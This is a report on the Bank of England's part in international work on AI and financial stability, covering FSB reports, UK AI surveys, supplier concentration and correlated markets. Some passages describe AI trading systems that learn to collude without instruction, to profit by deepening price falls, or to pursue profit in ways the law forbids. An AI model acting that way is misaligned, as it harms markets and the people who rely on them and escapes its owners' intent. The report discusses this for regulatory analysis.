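# The Bank of England's role in international work on AI and financial stability

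## The international bodies, the Bank's place in them and the FSB's 2024 report

The Bank of England is the central bank of the United Kingdom. It sets interest rates, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The FPC protects financial stability, which is the financial system's capacity to absorb shocks without disruption severe enough to harm the wider economy.

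Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of this work because financial firms now use it to assess borrowers, price insurance, catch fraud and write software, and many of them depend on the same few technology companies to provide it. Those companies serve customers in many countries, so central banks and regulators study the risks together in international committees, several of which include the Bank. Showing that the Bank's officials changed a committee's conclusions takes far more evidence than showing that they took part. Much of the evidence of influence is missing for the main international assessment of the subject, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published on 14 November 2024.

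### Four bodies and who speaks for Britain

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank that central banks own and use. It also does research and hosts several committees, including the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes common rules for banks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of securities markets. The Basel Committee and IOSCO are both standard-setting bodies, which write common rules for one part of finance. The FSB coordinates these bodies with each other and with national authorities.

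The FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and a country that ignores its recommendations faces some embarrassment but no penalty. The FSB works by agreement and by members monitoring one another. According to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*, a Plenary of 73 representatives makes every decision by consensus and adopts every report, a standing committee runs reviews in which members examine each other's progress, and the FSB reports the results to the G20 governments.

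Britain has three ordinary seats in the Plenary. The FSB's September 2026 list gives them to Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability; Gwyneth Nurse of the Treasury; and Nikhil Rathi of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates securities markets and the conduct of financial firms. It lists Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, separately as the FSB's chair, a post he took up in July 2025. The FSB's *Members of the Steering Committee* lists the Bank and the Treasury, but not the FCA, on the smaller committee that steers the work between Plenary meetings. Bailey has sat in the Plenary since 2018, according to American Banker's *BOE's Bailey nominated to lead Financial Stability Board*. Because seats go with offices, he sat there as head of the FCA until 2020.

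The Bank's position varies across the other bodies. It is one of the central banks that own the BIS, and its Governor sits on the BIS board. The Bank and the PRA are the UK members of the Basel Committee. The FCA represents the UK at IOSCO, but the Bank's work overlaps with IOSCO's because the Bank supervises clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the trade. The Bank belongs to the BIS's Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), which writes joint guidance with IOSCO for clearing houses and payment systems, including a 2016 text on resilience to cyber attacks. The FSB's membership list names only the head of each of these bodies, so it does not show what formal status the Bank has in IOSCO. None of the heads was British in September 2026: a Spaniard managed the BIS, the governor of Sweden's central bank chaired the Basel Committee, a Belgian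 chaired IOSCO and an Italian chaired the CPMI. In May 2024, an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission chaired IOSCO's working group on AI.

### What would count as proof

The Bank's "role" in this work can mean holding a seat on a body, chairing one, supplying evidence that others cite, or shaping what they conclude. Writers tend to treat these as the same, although each needs a different kind of proof.

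A dated membership list proves that the Bank had a seat at the FSB on that date. Because the FSB decides by consensus, the Bank could have objected to a report before the Plenary adopted it. The list does not show whether anyone at the Bank objected or suggested changes.

The Bank chaired a standing committee of the FSB throughout the preparation of the AI report. Bailey became chair of the committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation on 19 October 2021 (FSB, 2021). He still held the post in April 2025, when the FSB announced his nomination to lead the whole organisation (FSB, 2025), which Klaas Knot, president of the Dutch central bank, chaired while the report was being prepared. The report does not name the committee behind it, so Bailey's dates as chair do not show that his committee produced it. His committee develops policy. A different committee assesses vulnerabilities, meaning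 features of the financial system that can turn a shock into a disruption. Nellie Liang of the US Treasury took over that committee in 2023 and gave the keynote speech at the roundtable that fed into the AI report, so her committee seems more likely to have produced it.

The footnotes and the sentences they support show how a report used the Bank's papers as evidence. A Bank paper cited for a definition contributed less to the report than one cited for a finding.

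Influence on a conclusion is hardest to establish. A list of drafters, an early draft with the Bank's comments, or an FSB statement crediting the Bank with a particular point would help. Without these, one could still argue for influence if the Bank published a finding first, the FSB then cited the Bank for it, and no other source could easily have supplied it. Similarity alone proves very little, since dozens of authorities were reading the same research and talking to the same firms. The FSB also decides by consensus, so there are no votes to examine. Most of the 40 or so people in its secretariat are on loan from member authorities, so an official from any one of them could write a chapter without any public record of it.

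### The report of 2024 and its predecessor

The FSB had already covered the subject in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), which it described as a horizon-scanning piece, written when there was barely any data on adoption. The Financial Innovation Network drafted it after workshops in San Francisco and Basel with banks, AI firms and large technology companies. Its main concerns have held up well. The group thought that firms might come to depend on a few outside suppliers, that some of these could become systemically important while remaining beyond the reach of financial regulators, and that nobody would be able to predict how trading models would interact in a market when even their users could not understand them.

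An annex to the 2017 report names the 23 members of its drafting team. Three were British, all from the FCA. The list includes staff from the central banks of Brazil, Italy, Japan and Mexico but nobody from the Bank of England, although the annex adds that unnamed colleagues often helped. The Bank's absence from the list matters for any later claim of its influence, because the FSB had already named dependence on a few suppliers as a concern in that report, seven years before the 2024 one.

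The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) revisited that work after the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It drew on member authorities' experience, a literature review, and meetings with industry and others, including a roundtable held with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris on 22 May 2024.

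Four vulnerabilities stood out in the FSB's assessment:

- Financial firms rely on outside suppliers for specialised chips, cloud computing and ready-trained models, and because those markets have few sellers, trouble at one supplier could reach many firms at once.
- Firms that use the same models or data may trade, lend and set prices in similar ways, which could make market stress worse.
- AI can make cyber attackers more capable, and firms that adopt it give them more places to attack.
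- Firms may come to depend on models whose reasoning they cannot explain and whose training data they cannot check.

The FSB also listed fraud, disinformation that could start a bank run, and AI systems that pursue a goal such as profit in ways that their owners did not intend or that the law forbids.

The FSB wrote almost all of this in terms of what AI "could" do, because data on firms' use of AI were limited. Some national authorities had information about the firms they regulate, but it came mostly from irregular snapshots of narrow groups of firms, and they knew even less about unregulated firms. This gap affects the main argument, because whether reliance on suppliers threatens the system depends on how critical the AI service is (how badly its failure would hurt the firm) and how easily another supplier could replace it. The FSB could see that lenders and insurers used AI in their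 core business, but not whether it was central there or merely helpful.

The three recommendations follow from this and are mildly worded. The FSB, the standard-setting bodies and national authorities "may wish to" act on them. The first is to close gaps in data, for instance through surveys, regulatory reporting, public disclosure and more contact with AI developers. The second is to assess whether existing rules, domestic and international, deal adequately with the vulnerabilities; the FSB thought the rules already covered many of them. The third is to improve the authorities' ability to supervise AI, by sharing information across borders and sectors and by using AI tools themselves.

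The BIS's training arm condensed the FSB's 2024 report for supervisors in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). In October 2025 the FSB followed it with a report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption, which is summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on 12 sound practices for financial firms, according to Bacudo's *FSB consults on sound AI practices for financial firms* (2026).

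### What the report took from Britain

Unlike its predecessor, the 2024 report does not name its drafters. It has no annex of contributors and no acknowledgements, so the most direct evidence of who shaped it is missing.

The roundtable agenda (OECD, 2024) places the Bank close to the preparation of the FSB's report but does not show that the Bank influenced it. Lee Foulger, the Bank's director for financial stability strategy and risk, was to moderate the closed session on financial stability, which the organisers held expressly to inform the report. The speakers in that session came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the US Federal Reserve, the European Commission and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their questions included which risks AI could amplify, which uses deserved close monitoring, and where the monitoring had gaps. The report went on to answer recognisably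 the same questions. Later in the day, Amy Lee, who ran the Bank's financial technology hub, was to speak on regulation, and an FCA director was to moderate a session on consumer protection. Foulger's role is not evidence of influence, because the questions were already in the printed agenda and a moderator's task is to draw out other people's views.

Ten of the report's 132 footnotes cite documents from the Bank or the PRA, some written jointly with the FCA. Nine of the ten are in the chapters on how AI has developed and who uses it.

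The most substantial British contribution is the survey of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) that the Bank and the FCA ran among UK financial firms in 2019 and 2022. The FSB used it as evidence that firms could move quickly from experiment to deployment. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents using machine learning rose from 67% to 72%, and the share of their applications in use rose from 56% to 79%. The FSB also drew on the 2022 survey to report that firms saw compliance and anti-money-laundering work as the most critical areas for machine learning, that some lenders were moving away from traditional credit scoring for products such as car finance, and that insurers were using the technology to set prices.

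The headline numbers came with a warning that answering was voluntary, that 63% of firms did not reply in 2019 and 58% did not in 2022, and that the sample leaned towards larger firms. This warning deserves more weight than a footnote gives it. If 37% of firms replied in 2019 and 67% of those used machine learning, the survey established use at about a quarter of the firms approached. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 30%. Nobody knows how many of the other firms used machine learning, and their answers could have made the five-point rise larger or turned it into a fall. The FSB compared the British figures with a US Census Bureau survey from June 2024, in which only 4.7% of firms across the economy, and fewer than 6.7% in finance, used any of five AI technologies to produce goods or services. The two surveys measure different things, but the contrast led the FSB to suspect that some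 firms exaggerate their use of AI so as not to look left behind.

The FPC's record of its November 2023 meeting relates more closely to one of the report's conclusions. The FSB drew on the Bank's contacts with regulated firms to report that they were experimenting cautiously with language models, mainly on low-risk tasks. This caution is a theme throughout the report, but when the FSB makes the point in its discussion of cyber risk, it relies on the US Treasury, an American industry council and the Basel Committee. The Bank was one of several sources, and the FSB would probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

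The remaining citations matter less. The FSB cites a Bank article on how far banks and insurers rely on cloud outsourcing to describe what cloud computing is, though the article's subject seems relevant to the danger of depending on a few suppliers. Four Bank research papers, on subjects such as forecasting growth from newspaper text, illustrate how central banks use AI themselves. The PRA's 2023 supervisory statement on model risk is the only Bank document in the chapter on vulnerabilities, where it appears in a list of examples beside standards from the United States, Hong Kong and the international association of insurance supervisors.

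The passages on supplier concentration and market correlation cite no Bank source. The FSB's account of correlated markets repeatedly cites a 2020 paper by "Gensler and Bailey", but this is Lily Bailey, not the Bank's Governor. Both passages cite some British scholarship, by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and his co-authors. Danielsson was also due to speak at the Paris roundtable. Otherwise, the FSB drew its case about concentration largely from US Treasury work on cloud services, research on AI models and its own earlier guidance on outside suppliers, and its case about correlation from academic papers, the IMF, the OECD and its own 2017 report. Bank officials may have commented on drafts of these pages, as any member could, but the published text does not record any such comments.

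## Reliance on a few AI suppliers

The FSB's 2024 report warned that finance was coming to depend on a few AI suppliers, but cited no Bank source for the warning. When the FSB returned to the subject eleven months later, it took most of its figures from a survey by the Bank and the FCA, so the British contribution is fairly easy to trace. The figures need careful reading because a market with few sellers is not in itself a threat to the financial system.

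### How a concentrated market becomes a systemic risk

A bank that buys an AI service from another company has a third-party dependency. Service provider concentration occurs when many banks buy from the same few companies, or when one bank buys several services from the same company. Criticality is the harm that a service's failure would do to a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet its legal duties. Substitutability depends on how easily and quickly the firm can replace the service. The Financial Stability Board set out these factors in a 2023 toolkit on outside suppliers and applied them to AI in its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. A systemic risk arises only when the factors combine, so that a service fails that many firms use, cannot do without and cannot soon replace.

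The FSB divided the supply chain for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It took the scheme from *The AI supply chain*, a 2025 BIS paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti.

Specialised chips are the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain, but a failure in cloud computing, which is somewhat less concentrated, could disrupt banks sooner. Most banks use these chips through a cloud company rather than buying them directly. If the leading chip maker stopped deliveries, models already running in data centres would keep running, and banks would probably notice higher prices and slower expansion long before anything failed. A cloud outage can stop a bank's AI tools within minutes, and moving to another cloud is slow and expensive.

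The effect of losing a data supplier depends on how the data is used. A bank that loses a source of training data can keep using its existing model, but a trading model that needs a live feed of prices or news stops being useful when the feed is cut off.

Foundation models are large models that a specialist developer trains in advance and others adapt. They cost so much to build that few companies make the leading ones. A closed model usually runs on its developer's or a cloud company's machines, so a bank can suddenly lose access. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned parameters, the bank can store a copy on its own machines and keep using it even if the developer goes out of business. In July 2025, six of the 25 top-ranked language models on one public leaderboard were open-weight.

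Concentration varies most among applications, where firms can also most easily miss it. A bank might buy a fraud detector from one company and a customer service tool from another without knowing that both run on the same model. Several large technology companies also now sell chips, cloud services and models together and tune the models to their own clouds, so replacing a model may mean replacing the cloud as well.

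### The UK survey of 2024

The Bank and the FCA published their third survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 21 November 2024. The FSB's 2024 report had come out a week earlier, so it cited only the 2019 and 2022 surveys.

The new round had 118 respondents. Fifty were UK banks and building societies, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks; the other 31 included lenders, investment firms, payment companies and exchanges. The published results do not give the number of firms approached, so readers cannot work out the response rate. In the earlier rounds, more than half the firms approached did not reply.

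The regulators asked about machine learning in 2022. In 2024 they widened the survey to AI, which they defined broadly as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and added questions on generative AI. Some of the growth between the two rounds may come from the wider definition or from a different set of firms answering.

Respondents reported that outside suppliers had implemented 33% of their AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The share was 65% in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance. A use counted as third-party if a supplier carried out most of its development or deployment, which leaves room for judgement. The FSB learned from its members that some firms label a bought model they have modified as "third-party" while others call it "internally developed". A bank that adapts an American company's model could therefore report it as in-house, and the count would leave out the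 dependency. The share of all uses that relied on foundation models, 17%, partly corrects for this because such models nearly always come from outside suppliers.

These percentages are shares of AI uses, not firms, so the biggest banks have more influence on them. The median number of uses was nine across all respondents, 39 for large UK banks and 49 for large international banks.

The FCA deserves at least as much credit for the survey as the Bank, because five of the seven named authors worked at the FCA and two at the Bank.

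### What the FSB did with it

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB to examine how authorities could monitor AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. The FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It followed up with interviews and also met financial firms, academics and AI suppliers.

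Most authorities were collecting data on AI adoption, usually through surveys of firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Only a few had tried to establish how critical the AI services were, and the FSB found little evidence that anyone had studied in depth how easily firms could replace them.

The FSB responded with a list of indicators that authorities could use. Authorities could track adoption by compiling inventories of AI uses or, failing that, by counting patents and job advertisements. They could also count AI-related cyber incidents and fraud cases, and collect supervisors' findings about badly governed models. The FSB encouraged authorities to use these indicators but did not require them to. It also asked standard-setting bodies to work towards common definitions, because national figures are hard to compare without them.

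The FSB report's only case study is about suppliers of generative AI. It relies heavily on the UK surveys, which the FSB called "among the richest sources" of public information on the subject. The table shows some of the measures the FSB proposed alongside the figures it took from the UK.

| Test | Measures proposed by the FSB | Figures from the 2024 UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Share of AI applications that outside suppliers implement; share that use pre-trained models | 33%; 17% |
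| Concentration | Suppliers' market shares; number of critical services that depend on one supplier | Top three model suppliers: 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022 |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; services listed in firms' recovery plans | About 16% of third-party uses rated highly material |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers | None |

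The other national surveys in the case study gave the FSB much less information. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found that most firms used outside suppliers, that many smaller ones relied on them entirely, and that over 90% of the respondents using AI in 2024 used chatbots from AI companies. Japan's Financial Services Agency found that many firms bought AI from vendors, and that some chose open-source tools to limit their reliance on any one vendor. Both surveys are evidence of dependency, but the FSB did not report from either how concentrated the suppliers were or how much the services mattered.

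British evidence probably shaped the FSB's finding that concentration among model suppliers appeared to be growing. The Bank and the FCA published the figures first, the FSB cited them as evidence, and it had no comparable series from anywhere else. British evidence had much less influence on the broader conclusion that reliance on a few suppliers deserves monitoring, because the FSB had already reached it in 2017.

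The report does not name its drafters. Bailey chaired the Financial Stability Board when the report was published (Financial Stability Board, 2025), but the survey of members took place months before he took over.

The FSB also described the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, which the Bank and the FCA launched in 2020, as an example of how to consult industry. The forum held quarterly meetings and workshops on data, model risk and governance, and published a final report in 2022. The FSB drew no finding about suppliers from it. In May 2025 the two regulators set up a loose successor, the AI Consortium. Its four topics include concentration among model suppliers, according to Sheilah Mackie's summary of a letter on the PRA's AI work. The consortium could provide evidence for later international reports, but the FSB did not cite it in 2025.

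### What the 44% measures

The Bank and the FCA asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The 44% is the three most-named companies' share of all entries for models. It does not reflect spending or how heavily firms use a model, so a bank with hundreds of AI applications counts for no more than a lender with one. The FSB correctly reported this figure as a share of named providers, but it described the equivalent figure for cloud services, 73%, as about three-quarters of cloud "usage", which the regulators had not measured.

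The top-three share is a poor guide to systemic risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two sectors each have 100 firms and that every firm names three model suppliers. In both sectors, the three leading suppliers receive 132 of the 300 entries, or 44%. Firms in one sector use the models to summarise meetings, while firms in the other use them to decide which payments to release. If the three leading suppliers all failed for a day, people in the first sector would take their own notes, but in the second, wages and bills might go unpaid. If the payment firms had a tested replacement that they could switch on within an hour, the same failure would be only a nuisance, though the top-three share would still be 44%.

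The share does not determine how many firms are exposed. Those 132 entries could come from 44 firms that each named all three leaders, in which case the failure would not affect the other 56. They could also come from all 100 firms, if each named one leader and 32 named a second.

The rise from 18% is more informative than the level, although the change in scope affects both. Generative AI, which has few leading developers, spread through finance between the two surveys, so concentration probably did increase. Over the same period, the top three cloud suppliers' share of all those named fell slightly.

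The FSB wrote that UK firms rated "only about 16%" of third-party AI uses as highly material, but the Bank and the FCA reported the same 16% for all AI uses, whoever had built them. Suppliers' AI was therefore about as likely to be used for important work as AI in general. The FSB's word "only" could wrongly suggest that firms were keeping outside suppliers away from such work.

Firms also rated the materiality of their own uses, which is not quite the same as criticality. The regulators defined materiality by the impact of a use, including the sums and customers involved, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on solvency. The FSB judges criticality by what would happen if the service failed. A model that an insurer runs once a year to value a large portfolio could be highly material, yet the insurer might cope easily with a week's outage. The failure of a cheap tool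 that screens payments for sanctions could stop a bank's business in an hour.

### The survey of 2026

The Bank of England published the fourth round of the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Participation was again voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

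Outside suppliers now accounted for 39% of AI systems. Their share of the systems that firms rated highly material rose much faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53%. This 53% is not comparable with the FSB's 16%, which is the proportion of suppliers' systems that were highly material.

About 7% of all systems were highly material in 2026, down from 16%, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). If suppliers provided 53% of those and 39% of all systems, then roughly 10% of their systems were highly material, compared with about 5% of the rest. The number of highly material systems has risen since 2024, but both proportions have fallen, probably because firms have added many minor tools. In 2024 suppliers' systems were about as likely as in-house ones to be highly material, but by 2026 they were nearly twice as likely. However, ten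 firms reported 43% of all the systems, so a few large institutions could account for much of that shift.

Wraight reported that 24% of respondents in the new round claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, while 77% claimed it of systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Some 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

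According to DIGIT, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships, which again counts relationships, not use. The FSB suggested in 2025 that AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, could deepen the reliance because developers build them to connect with many of a firm's tools. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed some agents.

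### International guidance and the UK regime

Besides defining terms, the FSB's 2023 toolkit advised authorities to consider the suppliers behind a firm's direct contractors as well as the contractors themselves, and to include services that fall outside traditional outsourcing. Both points apply to AI. For example, a bank may use a freely available model or software library without a contract, and so have nobody to hold responsible when it fails.

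The Basel Committee addressed similar issues for banks in its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk*, on which it consulted in July 2024. The FSB cited the consultation as an example of work that could help authorities monitor AI without collecting the same information twice. The FSB also cited the committee's 2021 principles on operational resilience, under which banks map the internal and external links that their critical operations depend on. If the same AI supplier appeared on many of those maps, supervisors would have better evidence of systemic importance than a top-three share provides.

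The Bank had a seat on both bodies while they prepared these texts. It may also have chaired the work on the toolkit, which the FSB published in December 2023, if Bailey's policy committee was responsible for that work. It is unclear whether the Bank's officials shaped the content of either text.

The toolkit and the UK regime for critical third parties both focus on suppliers whose failure could harm many firms or the financial system as a whole. This similarity does not show whether the UK regime influenced the toolkit or the toolkit influenced the regime. Parliament gave the Treasury its power to designate such suppliers in June 2023, before the toolkit was published, but the regulators issued their final rules in November 2024, after it.

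The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several industry participants urged the Bank to use its membership of international bodies to bring national approaches to AI closer together. Their request is not evidence that the Bank had done so before.

Under the UK regime, the Treasury chooses which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. The first four are the European or UK arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA were to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The companies must meet rules, including on governance, cyber security and their own supply chains, but only for the services the financial system depends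 on. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

These companies operate globally, so overseeing them requires foreign partners. In January 2026 the British regulators signed a memorandum with their European counterparts on overseeing critical suppliers, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported. The EU had designated 19 critical suppliers two months earlier, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The memorandum is stronger evidence of the Bank's part in international oversight than any similarity of wording, though it covers cooperation with EU authorities and not global standards.

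The first designations cover cloud services far better than AI models. Google and Microsoft supply both, but the list includes no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) noted that the Treasury expects to add more companies over time. By November, the FPC was warning in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, were making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

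## AI models that move markets together

Market correlation here means that firms' trading, lending or pricing decisions move together because the firms use similar AI models or data. It can happen even when every supplier's service is working perfectly. Two funds that rent the same language model might trade in opposite directions because one asks which shares will rise this week and the other asks which companies will grow over ten years. Funds that buy from rival developers might still sell on the same morning because their models were trained on much the same text and respond to a piece of news the same way. Counting a supplier's customers is therefore not enough to establish whether they will act alike.

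### From similar models to forced selling

In 2024 the FSB gave four reasons why firms might end up with the same models or data. Firms may copy one another, which economists call herding. A supplier's model may improve as more customers use it and so attract more. Only a few models or data sources may be good enough, which is where this risk overlaps with supplier concentration. Because developers often keep their training data secret, firms may also share a source without knowing it.

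Language models make the last of these more likely. Most of them have the same basic design, and many learned partly from the same archives of web pages. A bank that adapts one with its own data keeps this common core. The FSB thought the effect on markets would be minimal if firms used these models to draft documents and find information, but could be significant if they used them to choose investments or manage risk. The danger extends beyond trading, because if many lenders rely on one credit model, a shock that the model misjudges could hit them all at once.

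Similar decisions become dangerous when firms make them with borrowed money. A fund that puts up £10 of its own money and borrows £90 can buy £100 of bonds. If the price falls by 5%, the fund loses half its own money, and it must sell £45 of its remaining £95 of bonds to restore the original ratio of debt to its own money. When many funds own the same bonds, their sales push the price down again and force further sales. In *Engaging with the machine*, a speech in Hong Kong, Breeden (2024) described this loop as a possible result of traders using the same AI models.

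Automation could speed up the loop. The FSB gave the example of software that moves a company's deposits as soon as bad news about a bank appears. It also warned that if many firms switched off their trading systems at once, they could worsen the stress they were trying to escape.

The chance that many funds sell at once depends heavily on whether they decide independently. In a hypothetical example, ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five sell together is about 0.16%, or roughly one trading day in two and a half years. If all ten follow the same model, the chance is 10%, or about 25 trading days a year. Even if only four funds share a model and the other six decide independently, the chance is about 4.7%.

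In all three cases, each fund has a 10% chance of selling on a given day, and an average of one fund sells per day. A supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would find no difference between the cases. Monitoring the risk therefore falls to bodies that look at the whole system, such as the FPC.

The FSB also argued that AI could make markets more diverse. AI could make it cheaper to design a strategy for each client, and asset managers were among the first to adopt customised tools. If AI also made it easier for new investors to enter, markets would have more kinds of participant. Firms have good reason to differ when they trade, since a strategy that everyone follows soon stops making money. They have less reason to differ when they measure risk or score borrowers, because using the standard model is cheap and easy to defend. Trading strategies could therefore stay diverse while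 the risk models that firms use to decide when to cut their positions become more alike.

### The argument inside the Bank

Jonathan Hall, a former trader who was then an external member of the FPC, made the most detailed British case six months before the FSB published its report. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he gave his personal views and described a possible future. He imagined two trading systems built on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's language models.

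The first system, which Hall called Val, estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. If Val beats human traders, investors move their money to it, the humans leave, and firms settle on whichever design works best. Prices then reflect news faster, but the market loses the people who would have disagreed. And as firms put more money into trading on the same small price gaps, they must borrow more to earn the same return. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 and needed a rescue.

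Hall accepted that Val and its rivals might be as varied as the humans they replaced if they used different data, settings and time horizons. He thought AI might even increase diversity at first and reduce it later. He described his view that correlation would eventually prevail as an intuition. That view depends on firms agreeing about which model is best, which he gave reasons to expect but no measurements to support.

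The second system, Flo, predicts what other traders are about to do. Flo might earn most when markets are unstable, and so learn to push a falling price down further. Several such systems could also collude without anyone telling them to. Hall cited a simulation by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders made profits close to those of a cartel. When prices contained little random noise, the traders cooperated until a price move triggered a change of behaviour. When there was a lot of noise, they learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price.

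That November, the FSB cited the same simulation in its discussion of AI systems that act outside the rules, but did not cite Hall there. The two discussions are similar because Hall and the FSB had read the same research.

Breeden's Hong Kong speech came two weeks before the FSB published its report, probably too late to affect it. She thought users were likely to converge on a few foundation models, and suggested stress tests to find out how trading models would react to one another. She also gave early figures from the UK AI survey, in which 11% of respondents used AI for algorithmic trading and another 9% planned to within three years. She said authorities should keep learning together, but that writing international policy might be premature.

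In April, the FPC adopted much of this as its own view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions, either because they used the same few models and data sets or because they separately arrived at similar designs. A shock could then cause a fire sale, in which firms that have borrowed must sell at almost any price. A fire sale in core bond markets could make it harder or more expensive for companies and households to borrow. The committee credited Hall with the point that an AI-driven market might be more efficient but less resilient, and repeated his warning that models could learn to profit from stress.

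The FPC also drew on international work, citing the FSB's 2024 report for the argument that customised investment could reduce correlation, and the IMF for the finding that market participants ranked herding and concentration as the top risk of generative AI in capital markets. On this subject, the Bank cited the FSB rather than the other way round. The FPC also cited the 2020 paper by Gensler and Lily Bailey that the FSB had relied on.

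The most original part of the FPC's paper is its account of hedge funds and firms that trade with their own money, which is based on conversations with people in the market. These firms mostly built their own models. They had found no single technique that worked best across a range of tasks, and when they used neural networks, they generally kept a person involved and limited the system with fixed rules. Fully autonomous trading needs far more good data than most markets can supply, and a neural network can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

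This evidence counts against Hall's fear of convergence, at least for 2025. Traders are building different models in-house and don't agree on which is best, whereas the funds in the illustration all follow one model. The traders could still own the same assets and have similar rules for cutting their losses, which is enough to cause a fire sale even without AI.

### What regulators can observe

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in 2025 and found that few collected any data on correlation. A few asked firms to rank herding against other AI risks, and a few relied on conversations with market contacts. There were no direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of a stress test. The FSB found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlation had affected markets so far.

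There is little evidence that AI models make markets move together, which could mean that the effect is small or that nobody can measure it. Prices often move together because investors have all heard the same news. To attribute a shared movement to AI, a researcher would need to know which firms used which models and what those firms would have done without them.

The FSB proposed three substitutes for direct measurement. Authorities could count the firms that use each popular model or data source, look for statistical links between AI adoption and price swings, and find out how much freedom firms give their AI systems. The FSB cited an early example of the second approach, a paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices changed when ChatGPT went offline. This result suggests that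 enough investors use the chatbot to affect markets, but it does not establish whether the chatbot leads them to make the same trades.

The third substitute depends on careful definitions, as the 2024 UK survey shows. Breeden said that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and in roughly half of these the decision was completely automatic. The FPC later reported the same 55% but described only 2% of uses as fully autonomous. Breeden and the FPC may have meant different things, since a program that applies a fixed rule without human help is automatic but hardly autonomous. An international indicator would need a single definition before anyone could use it to compare countries.

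In its 2025 report, the FSB cited the FPC's paper for the view that monitoring should be flexible and forward-looking, but not for its analysis of markets. On correlation, it cited the European Central Bank, the IMF, IOSCO and its own earlier reports. The Bank had published a detailed argument on the subject six months earlier, which the FSB could easily have cited. The FSB may have heard the argument in meetings, or it may have had other sources that made the same points.

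IOSCO had reported the same lack of data in March 2025, in a study of how firms use AI in capital markets and the risks of doing so. In May 2026 it issued a toolkit to help regulators supervise AI. The toolkit is not binding and covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO then ran a survey on firms' own governance, disclosure and record-keeping practices until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). After a sudden fall in prices, good records would help regulators work out whether AI systems at different firms had acted alike.

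Any British contribution to these texts would most likely have come from the FCA, which is Britain's member of IOSCO. The Bank's documented connection is that the FPC referred to IOSCO's work in its account of trading firms.

### The Treasury Committee's charge and the simulations

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. Hall testified that October (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The committee reported on 20 January 2026 that regulators were not doing enough. It urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach and run stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

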